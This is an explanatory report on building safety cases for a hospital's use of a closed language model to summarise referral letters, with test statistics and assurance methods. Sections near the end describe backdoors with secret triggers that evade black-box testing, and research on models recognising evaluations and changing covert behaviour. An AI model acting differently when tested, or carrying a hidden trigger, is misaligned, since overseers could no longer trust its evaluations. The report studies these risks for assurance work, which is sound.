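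Human review is the easiest safeguard to overestimate. Bloomfield and Rushby point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of sound summaries has little reason to suspect the next one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that people can do little if they lack the information, time or authority to intervene. The hospital's reviewers should therefore see the original letter next to the summary, have time to read it, and have the authority to withhold the summary.

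False alarms make the reviewers' task harder. If the check flags 38 real omissions a week and also flags 10% of the other 1,962 summaries, staff will get about 196 false alarms, roughly five for every real omission. The claim that staff correct every flagged summary would then need its own evidence. The hospital could slip summaries with known omissions into the queue and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as it removed these test cases before any clinician saw them.

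### The hospital's argument when the allergy field is empty

The hospital's argument fails if the allergy field of the patient record is empty, because the check then has no drug to look for and passes every summary.

An empty allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody has asked. New patients are the most likely to have an empty field, and the referral letter may be the hospital's only source of information about their allergies. An omission is also more dangerous when the field is empty, because neither the screen nor the prescribing software can warn about an allergy that isn't recorded.

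Suppose that the field is empty for 30% of letters, and that allergies and omissions are equally common whether or not it is filled in. Of the 40 omissions a week, the check cannot catch the 12 in letters where the field is empty. It catches 95% of the other 28, so 1.4 more get through on average. In total, 13.4 omissions a week get through, nearly seven times the target, even though the model is no worse and the check works as designed.

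The hospital can fix this by treating an empty field as "unknown". Its software checks the field before calling the model and sends every letter with an empty field to staff, who write the summary and fill in the record from the letter. Suppose staff overlook 1 allergy in 200.

| Each week | Allergy field filled in | Allergy field empty |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,400 | 600 |
| Letters that mention a drug allergy | 280 | 120 |
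| Who writes the summary | The model | Staff |
| Summaries that omit the allergy | 28 | 0.6 |
| Omissions that the check flags and staff correct | 26.6 | 0 |
| Omissions that reach the clinician | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The total is again 2.0 a week, which just meets the target. At four minutes each, the 600 handwritten summaries take 40 hours of staff time a week, but the model has no influence on the summaries of patients for whom the check is useless. If the model began to drop every allergy, the number of flagged summaries would rise from about 27 to 266. Provided that staff could still correct them, about 15 omissions a week would reach clinicians.

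A filled-in field can also mislead. The record may show "no known allergies" when the letter describes a reaction last month, or list only penicillin when the letter mentions penicillin and codeine. The 95% figure holds only if at most 1 omission in 20 involves an allergy missing from a filled-in field. If the share were 1 in 5, the check would miss 5.6 omissions instead of 1.4, and the weekly total would be three times the target. The hospital's claim about the check therefore depends largely on the quality of its own records, which it can audit without the developer's help.

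The hospital then lists its remaining assumptions about the model. Each has a number, a test and a consequence, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument no longer holds if a test fails.

| No. | Assumption about the model | Test | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | It omits the allergy from at most 1 in 10 summaries of letters that mention one | Summarise past letters with known allergies | More omissions reach the check, and staff may not keep up with the corrections |
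| M2 | Its omissions do not cluster on allergies that are missing from the patient record | Compare its real omissions with the records | The check flags fewer than 95% of them |
| M3 | It never names a drug in the allergy line in order to deny the allergy | Search the allergy lines for denials | The check finds the drug's name and passes a wrong summary |
| M4 | It is the snapshot that the hospital tested | Compare the identifier in each reply, and repeat a fixed set of letters | The evidence for M1 to M3 may no longer apply |

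None of these assumptions requires the model to understand medicine or to be accurate in general. The hospital could drop M3 if it rewrote the check to reject any allergy line that contains a denial. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses assumptions to link a manufacturer's safety case to those of its suppliers. The hospital could similarly use the numbered list, M1 to M4, to look for matching statements from the developer.

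### When "no worse than before" is a weak claim

Lee and colleagues also combine claims, arguments and evidence into four reusable patterns. In one, fixed controls limit the system and testing continues for unforeseen hazards. Another compares the system with an existing process when the right answer is unknown. A third renews the argument after every update, and a fourth shows that measured risks stay below stated thresholds. The hospital's argument mainly follows the threshold pattern, because the hospital has a numerical target and can find letters whose allergies it already knows.

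A comparison would be easier to write. The hospital might claim that the summariser omits no more allergies than the staff who used to write the summaries. The comparison matters because, if the old process was worse, refusing the new system would leave patients at greater risk. This kind of reasoning is also familiar, and the hospital would not have to argue about what absolute rate of omissions is tolerable.

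However, the comparison provides no more assurance than the old process did. If nobody measured how often staff missed allergies, "no worse than before" could describe a dangerous rate. Many of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed compared an AI system with a baseline without stating what assurance the baseline had.

Lee and colleagues' own case study shows that such a comparison may establish little. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers who scored suppliers' tenders. No correct scores existed, so they measured how often paired reviewers were inconsistent with each other on 200 synthetic tenders. The rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model, and they concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

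These figures measure agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. If the percentages refer to whole tenders, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one tender in 200. The study also set its acceptance limit at 5%, so a human and a model that were inconsistent in 4.9% of cases would have passed, despite doing clearly worse than two humans. The result may justify a further trial, but it does not measure whether the model scores tenders correctly.

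Staff and the model could miss the same number of allergies each week but put different patients at risk. Staff may miss allergies in letters of every kind, while the model may always miss them in one clinic's letter template, so that clinic's patients would bear most of the risk. A sound comparison would therefore cover each type of letter separately as well as the weekly total.

The omission rate can also drift upward if each new version only has to match its predecessor. If the hospital allows a margin of 0.1 percentage points at each update, the rate could rise from 2% to 3% over ten updates without any version failing its comparison. The hospital can avoid this drift by comparing every version with the original baseline or, better, with its absolute target.

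A comparison with the old process is strong evidence if the hospital has measured that process against known allergies, found its error rate tolerable, and set a small margin before testing the new one. Those steps also give the hospital most of what it needs for an absolute claim.

### The dispute over closed models in safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to how AI researchers write safety cases for frontier models. They argue that such a "case" is often a justification added once the model exists, which presents the model as safe because the developer's tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to the design decisions that reduced the risk of a crash, and test flights supply only part of the evidence.

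Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. More broadly, they worry about "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision already made. They also argue that AI researchers' appeal to the success of safety cases in other industries fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries use.

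The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have a partial defence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one prominent framework deliberately focuses on deployment decisions, and that its creators say others could adapt it to decisions about training. They support their alternative with an illustrative argument about two hazards, but report no trial showing that it works better. They also accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI. Their criticism of the missing arguments is convincing, but they have not shown that the full traditional method would make a frontier model safer.

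Their demand is aimed at the developer. A deployer of a closed model cannot meet it in full, because the deployer has no say in the model's training, but it can apply the demand to its own system. The hospital reduces risk through design when it withholds tools from the model, shows the allergy field on the screen and sends letters with empty fields to staff. A hospital that built the summariser first and then wrote "safe, see test report" would deserve the same criticism as the developers.

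Another objection is that high-stakes claims need access to the model's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby support much of this objection. They hold that testing alone is not enough for a critical system, and that engineers have to understand how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. With conventional software, engineers can gain this understanding by studying the code and design.

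Access to a model's weights would not provide the same knowledge, because nobody can yet read a large neural network the way an engineer reads a program. Lee and colleagues' review lists only six works that explicitly use evidence about internal mechanisms in safety cases, compared with about 40 that use tests and similar observations of behaviour. Access would still help researchers look for the cause of an omission. But if the objection holds, it counts against any critical use that depends on a neural network being highly reliable, whether or not its weights are public.

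Those who accept a closed model in a bounded role do not make that reliability claim. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes that an organisation decide separately for each part of a workflow whether AI takes part, what evidence this requires and what happens if the output fails. It rejects a single choice between trusting an AI's output and not trusting it. It also credits Bloomfield and Rushby with the idea that strongly assured guards, or different backup components, can compensate for a component with weak assurance.

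These positions overlap. Someone who demands access to internals and someone who accepts a bounded role could both reject a closed model that controls an infusion pump without any outside check, if the safety case depended on the model failing less than once in a million doses. They could both consider the hospital's summariser, where the argument depends on the model including the allergy in 9 out of 10 relevant letters. The main questions are how reliable the model must be with the guards in place, and whether anyone can test for that reliability from outside. On the hospital's figures, the bounded role is defensible, provided that the records are as complete as the argument assumes.

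### Open-ended uses leave guards little to check

A model's role stays bounded only if its task is bounded. To check an output, a guard needs a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, trusted data to apply the rule to, and a chance to intervene before the output causes harm. The summariser meets all three conditions. Its summary must contain every drug in the allergy field, which is the trusted data, and the software can hold the summary back until the check has run.

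Suppose the hospital also gave clinicians a chat assistant that answered any question about a patient. One clinician might ask for possible causes of a fever, and another for help wording a difficult letter to a family. No field in the patient record contains the right answer to either request. The hospital could still check whether an answer recommended a drug the patient was allergic to, but most harmful answers would not break any written rule.

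Bloomfield and Rushby note that when people use general-purpose language models for tasks they do at a computer, correctness is often hard to specify and check, and a user may recognise a good answer only on seeing it. Ordinary software can still verify some of an AI system's solutions, and engineers can look for bias by running the model several times with slightly different inputs. If the answers change when only a patient's ethnicity changes, something may be wrong, but answers that stay the same can still be wrong.

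An open-ended model can also cause harm when it works well. Bloomfield and Rushby give the examples of helping with biological weapons, political manipulation and computer attacks. A guard that checks for errors would let through a correct answer to a dangerous question, so the deployer would need to judge the request and the likely use of the answer. Few deployers can list every dangerous request in advance.

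Limits on the actions an output can trigger are effective even for open-ended tasks, because they do not depend on whether the output is correct. The hospital could stop its chat assistant from prescribing drugs, sending messages or changing records, but clinicians could still believe a wrong answer, because they would be using the assistant to get answers they could rely on. The argument would then depend mainly on how the model behaves across an unlimited range of questions, and on clinicians who are subject to automation bias. For a stronger argument, the hospital can replace the chat assistant with several narrow functions, such as listing current medicines or finding the latest kidney test, and compare each result with the part of the record that contains the answer.

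## What testing through an API can show

The hospital's safety case still contains a few assumptions about the model, such as how often it leaves an allergy out of a summary. The hospital can test these by sending letters through the API and comparing the summaries with the letters. It has to decide how many letters to send and what it may claim from the results.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

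Suppose the model omits the allergy from a fraction p of summaries. The hospital draws n letters at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of letters the model handles in real use. Each summary is then free of this omission with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n summaries are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli use the same statistical model for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

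If the true rate is p or higher, a clean run of n letters therefore has a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the hospital can claim that the rate is below p with confidence C:

C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below 1 in 100, the hospital needs 299 letters without an omission, because ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. When the rate is small, the number of letters needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

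The 95% describes how reliable the rule is. If a model's omission rate is 1% or more, a hospital following the rule would accept it at most one time in 20. To calculate the probability that this particular model meets the target, the hospital would also need an estimate, made before testing, of how likely different omission rates are, which the formula doesn't include.

The rule also rejects many acceptable models. A model that omits an allergy from 1 summary in 200, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 letters without an omission. A model that omits one from 1 in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time.

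### When some tests fail

If the hospital finds an omission during the test, it can still make its argument, but it needs to test more letters. The table gives the number of letters it needs for 95% confidence, depending on how many omissions it finds among them.

| Claimed rate | No omissions | 1 omission | 2 omissions | 3 omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
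| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

A longer test that tolerates some omissions is less likely to fail a good model. A model with a true omission rate of 0.3% passes the 299-letter test 41% of the time and the 773-letter test about 80% of the time.

The hospital has to choose its column of the table before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 299 letters, finds one omission, and continues to 473 because the table allows one omission in 473 letters. Under this combined rule, a model with a true omission rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%.

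After an omission, the hospital will probably want to rewrite the prompt and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that recommends a stricter approach, in which the tester keeps the failure and the successes in the count and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In one example, an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 tests if none fail, or 9,229 if one fails. Even if the failure came on the 4,602nd test, the assessor would still need another 4,627, slightly more than starting again would take.

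This strictness also has a practical reason. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that a prompt change which helps with 90% of cases may make the other 10% worse.

Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system whose programmers worked this way. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

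### Testing the model and the check

So far, the hospital has claimed that the model omits an allergy from at most 2% of summaries and that the automatic check misses at most 5% of those omissions. It could reach the same target of 1 in 1,000 with rates of 1% and 10%. The lower omission rate would require a better model or prompt, but the claim about the check would be easier to test. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% takes 29 omissions caught in a row, compared with 59 for a miss rate below 5%.

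For the model, the hospital needs 299 letters without an omission. It can read fewer if it tests only letters that mention an allergy, since only those can fail. If these make up 20% of the post, an omission rate of 1% across all letters equals a rate of 5% among those that mention an allergy, and 59 of those letters without an omission are enough. The hospital then also has to support the 20% figure, because if the share rose to 40%, the same model would omit allergies from 2% of all summaries.

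The 29 omissions are harder to collect. If 1% of summaries contain an omission, the hospital has to process about 2,900 letters to find that many, which is about a week and a half of post. Somebody also has to compare every summary with its letter, because reviewing only the flagged summaries would leave out the omissions that the check misses. At two minutes a letter, this takes about 97 hours.

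By then, the hospital has better evidence than the multiplication could provide. If the check caught all 29 omissions and staff corrected them, 2,900 letters have gone through the whole system without an uncorrected omission. Another 95 letters without one would bring the total to 2,995, enough to support the target directly at 95% confidence. This test also includes any letters on which the model and the check fail together. The same letters would not support the separate claim about the model, because 29 omissions in 2,900 letters show only that its omission rate is below about 1.4%, at 95% confidence.

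Splitting the target therefore saves work only if the hospital gets its omissions some other way. Staff could delete the allergy from 29 good summaries in an afternoon and run the check on them. With the 299 letters for testing the model, that makes 328 tests instead of 2,995. But these planted omissions may be easier to catch than the model's own. When staff delete the allergy, the drug's name usually disappears from the summary. The model may drop the allergy but still mention the drug, for example as something the patient took last year, and a check that searches for the name would pass that summary. The hospital can reduce this problem by adding every real omission it finds to the test set for the check.

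The hospital can also claim only 90% confidence in the two 95% claims together. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is up to a 10% chance that at least one is. To get back to 95%, the hospital could test each claim at 97.5%, which takes 368 clean letters for the model and 36 caught omissions for the check.

### How clean results can mislead

All these numbers are valid only if the test letters resemble future letters. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The hospital therefore cannot simply adopt another hospital's omission rate, even if both use the same snapshot.

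Suppose that 5% of the hospital's letters are handwritten and that the model omits an allergy from 1 in 5 of its summaries of them. These letters alone produce an overall omission rate of 1%. If the hospital takes its test letters from an electronic archive in which 1 in 10,000 is handwritten, a test of 299 letters has a 3% chance of including a handwritten one.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a limit for cases where a condition is rare in testing but common in use. On the figures above, any method of analysing the 299 results would have a worst-case expected error of at least about 0.24 percentage points in the estimated omission rate, more than twice the hospital's target of 0.1%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its bounds describe the worst case, not typical models. It also assumes that the tester has no access to the inputs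 the system receives in use. That is often true of an outside auditor, but the hospital receives those inputs every day and can draw its tests from them.

The tests may also repeat one another. If 300 letters come from 30 clinics, ten from each, and each clinic uses one template, a clinic's ten letters may all succeed or fail together. If they always do, the hospital has only 30 independent tests, and a run with no failures shows that the failure rate is below 9.5%, not below 1%.

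Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much it matters if tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) analyses a case in which a cautious calculation that allows for this doubt gives nearly the same confidence as one that assumes independence. Salako and Muhammad, however, cite results in which small departures from independence have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that further tests without a failure can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because a very long run of them may mean that the tests are all alike. This does not happen if the software may be entirely free of faults, but that is not plausible for a language model.

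Experiments with ordinary software support the earlier warning that the model and the check may fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers never spoke. For the hospital, badly scanned letters would be harder inputs.

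Small trials may not reveal such a link. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Test results also depend on how reliably the grader decides whether each summary passed. The hospital might use a second language model to read the 299 letters and summaries, because people are slow and expensive. If this grader misses 1 omission in 5, the hospital needs 373 letters with no reported omissions, rather than 299, to support the same claim. This correction works only if the grader's misses are unrelated to the kind of letter. If the grader overlooks the same oddly worded allergies as the summarizing model, testing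 more letters will not reveal those omissions. Clinicians can list the allergies in the test letters beforehand, so that the grader only has to compare that list with the allergies in each summary. A person can then check a sample of the summaries that passed.

**Different outputs for the same letter.** Badagi and colleagues point out that a model may give different outputs for the same prompt, so one good summary of a letter does not show that the next will be good. If the model drops the allergy from a particular letter in 1 call out of 10, a single test of that letter passes 90% of the time. The bound on the overall rate still holds if the hospital calls the model in the same way in testing and in use, because that rate averages over calls as well as letters. Testing 299 different letters once gives better evidence about the overall rate than testing 30 letters ten times each. Repeated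 calls are useful for a few especially dangerous letters, since 29 clean summaries of the same letter show that the model omits its allergy in fewer than 1 call in 10.

### Failure rates too low to test

Ordinary testing can check a target of 1 failure in 1,000. For aircraft controls, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Multiplying the failure rates of several components does not solve this problem, because it assumes that they fail independently.

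Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If all an observer knows about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next period of the same length. By the same formula, after 2,995 letters without an uncorrected omission, the hospital has only a 60% chance of getting through next week's 2,000 without one.

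According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

An API makes it easy to run many tests in parallel, so a deployer could run more than Butler and Finelli thought possible for a flight computer, but someone must still establish the right answer for each test. An infusion pump with a target of one failure in a million doses would need almost three million correctly graded tests without a failure, and the results would apply only to the model snapshot tested.

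### Bringing earlier evidence into the calculation

Bayesian methods let an assessor start with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and update it with test results. A strong prior reduces the number of tests needed, so it becomes part of the safety case and needs evidence of its own. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement will remain part of such arguments, because nobody can be certain about a system's reliability.

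Few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires probabilities for only a few broad ranges of failure rates. It then uses the prior that fits those probabilities and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

The hospital might state only that it is 90% sure, from earlier evidence, that uncorrected omissions are no more frequent than 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits this puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the target of 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean letters, the hospital's confidence that it meets the target is

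0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This approach reaches 95% confidence after 830 letters, compared with 2,995 under the simple rule. If the hospital were only 50% sure at the start, it would need 3,270. The two approaches define confidence differently, but much of the reduction comes from the starting belief.

Salako and Muhammad list some possible grounds for a prior: successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. The hospital can offer only the first of these.

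According to Littlewood and Strigini, if n comparable products from a developer have all succeeded and the observer has no other information, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If five earlier snapshots all met the hospital's target, the next has a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, of meeting it. This assumes that the snapshots are comparable, which the hospital cannot verify. The 86% also applies only to the target of 1 in 1,000, so even five successes out of five would not justify being 90% sure that the next snapshot meets a target of 1 in 10,000.

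An assessor who lacks good grounds for a prior needs many more clean tests to reach a cautious conclusion. In the example that took 4,602 clean tests, Salako and Muhammad replace the assessor's complete prior with a few statements that agree with it, and the requirement rises to 46,861. With some sets of beliefs, no number of clean tests is enough after a single failure.

### What outputs alone cannot reveal

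Everything so far uses black-box access, in which the tester chooses inputs and reads outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough, and compare it with three other kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester receives | What the tester can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for harmful inputs |
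| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Searches that use those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Review of the developer's methods and data, better-targeted tests |

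Casper and colleagues argue mainly that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its outputs. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they have missed rare failures as a result. They also cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it produced a good answer. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

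The argument is strongest for behaviour that somebody has hidden. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The formula for finding an omission by random testing also applies to backdoors, so a trigger present in one test input in ten million would take about 30 million tests to find with 95% probability. Srivastava shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, somebody with a secret key could activate unsafe behaviour that no practical amount of black-box testing would uncover.

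*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. Such testing gives evidence about the actual system, whatever technology it uses, and testers can repeat it cheaply. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, so the disagreement is mainly about which claims need more evidence than queries can provide.

The hospital can show that the model omits few allergies from ordinary letters by comparing the model's outputs with the letters. Showing that no input could ever make the model behave badly would require much more than an API, and perhaps more than anyone can yet provide. The hospital can do even random testing only as far as the developer's contract permits.

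### Models that recognise tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. The claim is false if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently when tested.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked in several wordings which kind each was. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest scored highest.

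These scores measure an ability that a model may have without using. Li and colleagues asked models the question directly, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. The researchers also could not rule out that a model answered dishonestly.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being in a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of test recognition. Safety-related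 behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found that adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on their answers.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found signs of recognition in fewer than 5% of cases, in every condition, for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models in its tests very rarely mentioned being tested, but cautions that they may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently. The hospital could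 not repeat that measurement on a closed model.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The hospital is in a better position than that evaluator. Most of this research concerns scheming, deception and dangerous requests, where a model might behave well because it is being observed. It is less obvious why a model would list allergies more carefully in a test, and the hospital can test the system without settling that question. Before launch, it can run each week's real letters through the finished system while staff continue to write the summaries that clinicians use. The letters, prompt and account are the same as in later use, so the model has almost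 no way to recognise a test. At 2,000 letters a week, the 2,995 letters arrive within 11 days, and most of the cost is staff time for checking the summaries.

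## Using the developer's own safety evidence

The hospital can test the model only by sending it letters. The developer has evidence that the hospital cannot produce, including results from tests of the model's internals, records of how it trained each version, and knowledge of which version its servers are running. If the hospital could cite this evidence, it would have less to test and fewer assumptions to defend. Other industries already do this by having each company in a supply chain argue for the safety of its own part.

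### What the supplier guarantees and the buyer shows

In a modular safety case, the supplier of a component guarantees that it has certain properties under stated conditions. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, shows that its system meets those conditions. The integrator can then use the guaranteed properties as sub-claims without repeating the supplier's argument.

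*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a report on a German workshop about machinery, gives the example of a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. The supplier claims that the component is always right if some assumptions hold. Some of these are about the data the component receives, and can be covered by the safety case for the part that supplies it. Others restrict how people may use the machine. For example, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the factory may have to limit what they wear. The integrator checks that each assumption matches either another supplier's guarantee or a restriction the integrator can enforce.

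A supplier might publish its guarantees but keep the argument behind them secret. The workshop paper considers this as a way to protect intellectual property but warns that it has limits, because organisations with different knowledge find different flaws in an argument. A hospital clerk, for example, might see at once that the developer had tested no handwritten letters.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a machine-readable version of this method. Each claim has six parts: an identifier for the property, a description in words, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Rules then combine the claims. In Zhao's example, a chatbot's knowledge base holds 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95. When somebody adds 2,000 documents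 that score 0.80, the software calculates a new score of 0.92. The software also monitors the running chatbot, alerting an engineer if the rate of factual errors reaches 3% and restoring the previous version if it exceeds 4%.

This is a proof of concept with illustrative figures, and its rules need as much scrutiny as its data. For two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests cautiously taking the lower of their two robustness scores, 0.6 rather than 0.8. But if the models fail on different inputs, both may be right on only 40% of inputs, and the pair could score below 0.6, depending on how it settles disagreements. The hash is a bigger problem for the hospital, which could not compute it without the model's file and would have to trust whatever hash the developer sent.

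### What a guarantee about a language model would contain

To help the hospital, a guarantee must give a type of error, a rate and the conditions under which that rate holds. A guarantee that the model "summarises accurately" gives none of these. A usable one might state that a named snapshot of the model, called with a given prompt and settings, omits the allergy from at most 1 in 20 summaries of typed English referral letters that mention one. The developer would add the number of test letters, the number of omissions, the confidence level and the grading method. It would also state which kinds of letter the model did worse on, how long the guarantee lasts and which changes would end it.

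The hospital would then have to show that its use meets the conditions. If some of its letters are handwritten, it could send those to staff or test the model on them itself.

An error rate of 1 in 10 in such a guarantee would be enough for the hospital's argument. The workshop paper estimates that models trained on data get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 common classification tasks wrong, even when engineers take the usual precautions. That estimate dates from 2022 and does not cover summaries, so it is only a rough guide.

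The conditions have to include the prompt. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Supply Chains* that AI components can change when they are combined. After fine-tuning, in their example, it is hard to separate the effects of the original model from those of the further training. A prompt leaves the weights alone, but it can still change how often the model omits an allergy, so a rate the developer measured with its own prompt may not hold for the hospital's.

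The table applies this to the hospital's four assumptions about the model.

| Assumption | What the developer could guarantee | What the hospital would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| M1: the model omits the allergy from at most 1 in 10 summaries of letters that mention one | A rate for a named snapshot, prompt and type of letter | It uses the same prompt, and its letters are of that type |
| M2: omissions do not cluster on allergies missing from the patient record | Nothing, because the developer does not have the records | The whole assumption |
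| M3: the allergy line never names a drug in order to deny the allergy | A rate of such denials for a fixed prompt and format | It uses the same prompt and format, and its check can handle the remaining denials |
| M4: the model is the snapshot that the hospital tested | The servers run this snapshot, with the same filters and settings as before | It calls the right identifier |

The hospital can test M1, M2 and M3 with its own letters and records, but it cannot settle M4 this way because only the developer or the host knows what is running on the servers. A guarantee of the model's identity would therefore be more useful to the hospital than another test score.

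### What developers publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can find out about a model once it is in service. It scores nine developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, model retirements and safety tests. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four further questions apply to seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

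The developers' mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8. Six hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

One person scored all nine developers, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author audited whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the developers again, so nobody knows how closely a second scorer would have agreed. Where all nine developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

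The individual answers are more useful to a deployer than the average.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can call | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |
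| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 |

Most of these developers publish substantial safety results, but the hospital can rarely tell whether the results apply to the snapshot it calls. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for models it names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can call a snapshot named "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

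Anthropic is the partial exception, because it states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for dangerous capabilities, but it does not describe the model that customers use.

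### The missing chain of custody

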